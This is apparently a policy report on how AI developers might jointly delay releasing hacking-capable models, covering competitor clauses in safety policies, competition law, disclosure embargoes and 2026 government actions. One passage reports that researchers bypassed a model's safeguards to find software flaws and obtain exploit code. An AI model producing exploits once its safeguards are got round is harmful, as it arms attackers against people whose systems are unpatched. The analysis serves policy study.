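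Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can raise the danger, and that knowing more about each other's capabilities tends to raise it too. This is a concern for 2026, when every developer could see from published test scores roughly how close the others were. But their model exaggerates the pressure on a company deciding about a hacking-capable AI model, because it has a single race with one winner, whereas a company that fell behind in April 2026 could be ahead by September. A narrowing lead probably still pushes real developers towards less caution.

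### What safety policies say about competitors

The leading American developers have anticipated this pressure by including competitor clauses in their safety policies. These clauses let a developer relax its limits if a rival has or releases similar capability.

Anthropic once made its main promise without such a condition. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the precautions that each level of capability required, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that arrangement on 24 February, six weeks before the Glasswing announcement, and added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The wording in force from July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains two promises to "delay AI development and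 deployment as needed":

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

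Neither promise applies when a close rival has weaker safety measures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi calls this the most likely scenario and presumes Anthropic would then go ahead.

The promises don't cover hacking either. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. thezvi noted that the February rewrite had dropped cyber operations from the policy, though OpenAI and Google kept them in theirs. So nothing in the policy required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Five days before announcing Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it. Withholding the model, the industry's best-known case of restraint, was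 therefore a decision left to the company's leaders.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if Anthropic will soon have a "highly capable" model, its promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or good evidence that all competitors with such models are safe. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead, and it can't easily see inside other companies to establish that they are safe.

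OpenAI's clause is easier to apply to hacking. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another leading developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI rigorously confirms this and judges that lowering the safeguards it requires of itself in that area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it may lower them. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

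A less prominent passage in the same framework applies to ordinary release decisions. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to tell the public when they do this.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published ten days after the Glasswing announcement, has the loosest wording. It states that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk, whether of hacking or of other misuse. The passage doesn't require Google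 to stay ahead of the weakest rival or to announce that it has relied on the comparison. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy, criticises Google's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters about rivals | Whether they are close, and whether they are safe | Whether one has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Whether similar public models have few safeguards |
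| What the developer may then do | Go ahead without the promised delay | Require weaker safeguards of itself, but stronger than the rival's | Treat its own release as adding little risk |
| Covers hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice | In its risk reports, with redactions | Required | Not required by the passage |
| Known use by early December 2026 | None | None | None, though outsiders might not know |

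Anthropic says in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI arguably had a chance to use its clause at the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but it strengthened its safeguards for Astra instead. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may be changed or removed.

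### A reason to wait, or an excuse to ship

The companies defend these clauses by arguing that restraint by one developer protects nobody if the others carry on. Anthropic argues in its policy that if the careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In June Anthropic wrote that a pause in AI development by a single laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one and mainly changes who is in front.

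This is a good argument against an unconditional promise to stop building models. It is a weaker argument for releasing a hacking model early, because even a few months' head start lets defenders fix flaws, and those flaws stay fixed when a rival releases its model later.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic changed its policy in February. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. A LessWrong commenter replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise and making it conditional was a massive change. thezvi reports a worry about the effect on everyone else: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

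Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. If developers judge a release only by the risk it adds, each release can justify the next. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each raises the risk of a major attack by 5% over the existing level. Each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 28%. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than its rival slows this increase, though the rule is easy to meet when the rival has published its weights. Google's passage has no such requirement.

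In the two-developer game, a conditional policy is most useful when g is low. A developer that credibly announces "we will wait as long as you do" gives its rival the assurance it needs, and both can settle on waiting. None of the three companies' policies makes this commitment for models that can hack. OpenAI and Google describe when a rival's conduct would let them loosen their safeguards, and Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors don't cover hacking. A competitor reading these policies learns that its own release might loosen everyone's safeguards, but gets no assurance that the others would wait if it did.

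## Ways to coordinate: agreements, governments and competition law

No leading developer has promised to hold back a model capable of hacking for as long as its rivals do. A common delay would require developers to copy one another, share tests and warnings, agree on a date or obey a government. The table lists these arrangements from loosest to firmest.

| Arrangement | Who has to join | What they agree to | How a breach would show | Are Chinese developers covered? |
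|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Nobody | Nothing | There is nothing to breach | They can copy it, as Z.ai did for two weeks |
| Shared tests and warnings | Developers and government testers | Early access for testers, and warnings to one another | Often it wouldn't, since outsiders can't see what a developer keeps to itself | No, though AISI and CAISI test their models anyway |
| Agreed delay | Every developer close to the lead | A common earliest release date | At once, when a model goes on sale early | Only if they sign |
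| Government order or law | Every developer under that government's authority | Nothing, because it is compulsory | Through inspections, reports and the release itself | Not by American orders, unless they do business in the US |

### Imitation without an agreement

Developers can copy each other's release restrictions without negotiating an agreement. Anthropic withheld a whole model in April 2026, Z.ai adopted parts of the idea in August, and OpenAI held back the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September. None of them promised to continue, so any of them could stop.

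Imitation is also the safest course legally. American competition law punishes agreements, so companies that each decide alone, even under public pressure, run little risk, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* But they have to be careful about what they say in public, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against a company that merely invites a rival to collude. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told analysts on a call how the company would end a price war with its only rival. A developer that announced "we will wait three months if OpenAI does" would be making a similar kind of offer, though for a much better reason. In the two-developer game, such an announcement would let both companies settle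 on waiting, but a cautious lawyer might well advise against it.

### Shared tests and warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Just Security also lists Amazon and Meta as members, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. If one member finds that its latest model can break into well-protected systems, it can warn the others before they release something similar. But the others don't have to delay their releases after a warning, and a member that withheld one would probably face no consequences.

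Joint testing has been limited as well. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, but only on models that were already public, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Those tests came too late to affect the models' release. Competition law may be part of the reason, because access to a rival's unreleased models and private research carries more legal uncertainty, according to a March 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

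Government testing avoids this problem because developers can show AISI and CAISI an unreleased model without showing it to a competitor. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes agreements under which developers often hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026). Experts from across the government can join the tests, and some tests may take place in classified settings. CAISI may therefore know how close two rivals are before either does. But the agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can't make a developer wait for its results.

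In an open letter in August, the developers also urged organisations to use "the defenders' window" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026), but the letter didn't commit the signatories to keeping that window open.

### An agreed delay

Rival technology companies already agree to delay publishing some security flaws. When a flaw affects several companies' products, they often accept an embargo, under which nobody publishes the details before a set date, so that all of them can prepare patches.

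The best-known example is Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors save time by working ahead on steps they may not need. A malicious program could use them to read memory it should not have been able to access. Google researchers reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Google's team normally publishes after 90 days, but it agreed to wait until 9 January 2018. Companies that compete in chips, operating systems and cloud computing worked on the repairs in secret for seven months. Other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology, found the flaws independently during that time and also kept them secret.

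The embargo ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them hurrying to add an unusual kind of memory protection. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked them to leave AMD's chips out of the change and explained the kind of attack those chips resisted, which gave readers a good idea of where to look. The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's chips on 2 January. The next day a researcher outside the group announced that he had reproduced the attack, and the companies published.

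The embargo held for 216 of its planned 222 days, but it left many people out. Several smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news. Intel hadn't told the US government, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba.

An agreement to delay AI models would be easier to keep than the chipmakers' embargo in one respect, because it wouldn't depend on secrecy. The repair work revealed the flaws the embargo was meant to hide, whereas a release date can be public, and everyone would see if a developer broke it. But developers would have more incentive to break the agreement. A chipmaker that leaked the flaws would have exposed its own customers, while a developer that releases early can win customers from those that wait.

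The developers would also have to agree on which models the delay covers. A company could claim that its new model fell just short of the threshold, and developers could dispute the results of the main tests, since Anthropic, OpenAI and CAISI have all scored ExploitBench differently. CAISI or AISI would probably have to run one agreed test on every model.

Suppose the members agree not to release before date A, and the first developer outside the agreement offers the ability on date O. If defenders got access on date s, then

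head start = min(A, O) − s

Delaying closed models adds nothing to defenders' head start once an open-weight model has similar skills. By 9 July 2026, day 93 after the Glasswing announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. On about day 143, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had roughly caught up in the same skill. An agreement among all the American developers could therefore have added at most about 50 days to the head start in building exploits, and less to the extent that OpenAI's safeguards were already keeping attackers out.

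Those 50 days could still have mattered a great deal. In the earlier worked example, maintainers fix the worst flaws first and a typical organisation takes three months to install each patch. That organisation has removed about 2% of the danger by day 93 and 68% by day 143.

### When an agreement to delay is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause in AI development could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. An agreement only to delay releases restricts less,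 but rivals would still be agreeing on when to sell.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company could spend years in court finding out, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it caused. Even if federal officials declined to sue, customers and state attorneys general could bring their own cases.

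The legal risk depends on how the developers set up the arrangement. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause at its own developer and at others working on similar models. A formal agreement between the developers is the riskiest option. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The terms that would make developers trust the arrangement, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that the developers had made an agreement.

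Embargoes like the one on Spectre and Meltdown raise much less difficulty under competition law, because the companies agreed only to keep quiet about the flaws and kept selling their chips. But ProMarket argues that a security alliance in which large technology companies share sensitive information risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

The White House has shown little interest in such cases. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a senior economic adviser, urged enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI. He saw no concentration problem because at least five leading laboratories kept overtaking one another. This competition is good for customers, but it also means that no developer can count on a long head start.

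European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. If restricting competition is the agreement's object, the European Commission doesn't have to prove that it had any effect. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that rivals can break the law without discussing prices, although an agreement to make products safer has the opposite aim to the carmakers' agreement.

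Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Developers could point to the attacks that a delay would prevent, but they would find it harder to show that the delay was necessary if safeguards on a released model would work nearly as well. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. American developers that sell in Europe would need to meet these conditions even if Congress exempted them from US antitrust law.

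### Exemptions that exist and one that senators have proposed

In 2015 Congress temporarily exempted companies that share technical details of cyber threats from antitrust law, and it has since had to extend the exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for joint research projects that notify the government. Just Security calls it a poor fit for AI safety work, which is often too informal and fast-moving for a written contract. Companies can also ask either competition agency for an opinion in advance, but an answer often takes months, so a five-month head start could end before it arrives.

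The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. In its reply, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further. It would let companies share information about AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restrictions. The risks it lists include AI that substantially helps someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon, so an agreement to hold back models like Mythos Preview would probably qualify.

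Companies relying on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. That could be difficult because a developer short of computing power, as Anthropic reportedly was in April, would gain commercially if its rivals delayed too, and a plaintiff would surely mention that.

The attorney general could also ask a court to block an agreement likely to increase AI security risks overall. Under the bill, those risks include threats from AI development by hostile states. The Justice Department could therefore object that a long delay would let Chinese developers catch up.

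### Voluntary frameworks in Washington

If Congress ordered developers to wait, most of the competition-law problem would disappear, because developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming soon. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told officials to design a framework for reviewing the most capable models, but ruled out any mandatory licence or approval before release, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

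The framework is close to an official form of staged release. The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Thirty days would give maintainers time to write some patches, but an organisation that takes three months to install them would get no protection before the release.

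Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, that smaller developers were unhappy at being left out, and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers. The director's decision is based on a classified test of hacking ability. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that a public test might help attackers improve their own systems, but says outsiders can't check whether officials treat all developers alike. Developers can't check either, so the framework gives them little assurance that a rival is waiting too.

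On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements and does not set a common delay.

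Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the force had told developers to report incidents. Developers may feel safer cooperating when the head of a competition agency asks them to, but the FTC can't stop anyone else from suing them.

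### One developer: the order against Fable 5

The government did use compulsion once, against a single company. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

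The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also produced code showing how to exploit it. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic complained that officials had given it no specific details of their concern and argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a commercial model.

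Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests don't rule out that the same technique could have led to something worse. But if Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted the ability that worried the government could have bought it from OpenAI throughout the ban.

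On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had added its new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

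The order kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days without delaying any rival. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen. The first American organisations to get it back waited two weeks, and partners abroad waited longer. The defenders still had Anthropic's older models, but for those weeks the order shortened the lead it was presumably meant to protect. The government did gain more influence over Anthropic's later releases. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all the leading developers.

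### Two developers: the weaknesses in encryption

In the autumn, while testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government. On 2 December the NSA called on organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the agency cited discoveries by leading AI companies.

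The announcements caused some confusion. Two days before the NSA's call, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the newer encryption. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge the danger and that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

On 5 December the two companies published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not promise to stop looking for such weaknesses, and argued that slowing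 legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate. Neither could easily sell an attack on the internet's encryption, so neither lost much by keeping it secret, and both would have shared the blame if criminals had used it. An agreement to keep quiet about a weakness resembles an ordinary disclosure embargo, which makes it safer under competition law than an agreement to delay a product. The government could also talk to each company separately. According to Caputo and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, treated the companies' conduct as a test of the September accord.

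Secrecy only works until another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, though. Two companies made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a third could too, and the companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the end of June 2027, about seven months after the statement. If one other laboratory has a 5% chance of finding the weaknesses in any given month, the chance that it finds nothing in seven months is 0.95⁷, or 70%. With three such laboratories, the chance that none finds them is 34%.

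It would also be hard to tell if either company broke its promise. Everyone can see when a model goes on sale, but the public can't check who has access at either company, and a foreign intelligence service that obtained the findings would use them quietly.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and slowdowns that backfire

Many of the people who build these models want a wider agreement. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.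 They did not call for an immediate halt.

The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a copy of the list from that day with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk starting one alone.

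The statement concerns AI that automates AI research, a larger issue than hacking, and it wasn't binding. Non-binding statements can have little effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused. The new statement is more credible because the companies' own leaders supported it, but it left the next step to the US government.

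In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic warns that a badly coordinated slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". It wants several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

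The warning applies less to staged release than to a halt in development. A developer that delays a release can keep improving its models, so a careless rival doesn't automatically gain on it. A delay is also easier to verify, because anyone with an internet connection can see whether a model is on sale, while an inspector would need access to data centres to confirm that a company had stopped training. However, a developer that delays a release loses revenue it could spend on chips. If only American companies delayed their releases for a year, Chinese developers could win their customers and spend the revenue on catching up.

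### Reaching Chinese developers

The US government can slow Chinese developers down without their consent by limiting what they can buy. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because of the chips' general military uses. In January 2025, the Commerce Department cited the danger of offensive cyber operations more directly, as part of its justification for a broader rule on chips and model weights. It abandoned the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

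Also in January 2025, the department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending American technology to a listed company without a licence. Nineteen months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The restrictions may have delayed Z.ai, but it still took less than five months to roughly match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai made the improvement entirely in post-training, which usually needs much less computing power than training a new base model, so a shortage of chips may have mattered less than US officials hoped. Chip controls also affect only how soon a Chinese developer reaches a given ability, not whether it releases the model's weights afterwards.

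A law could make rival developers give defenders a head start if it applied to everyone who sells in a large market. The European Union's AI Act covers Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that their models help people carry out cyberattacks. But the Act has no fixed waiting period for defenders, and a company that stays out of Europe can still publish model weights that Europeans download.

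The remaining option is an agreement with Beijing, which has direct authority over Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The two governments have made narrower agreements before. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins afterwards, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covers the release of AI models.

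A joint delay on weights would be easier to check than the 2015 promise, because everyone sees a published model the same day, while investigators can take months to trace a break-in. It also wouldn't require anyone to share flaws, which a Chinese company that joined an embargo like the one on Spectre and Meltdown today could have to report to its government within days. Beijing would still need a reason to agree. Protecting Chinese hospitals and banks could be one, since they are as exposed to criminals with open-weight models as American ones are. But if the government sees free downloads as a way to spread Chinese technology, as the House committee chairs believe, it would be giving up something it values to extend a head start that began with American companies.
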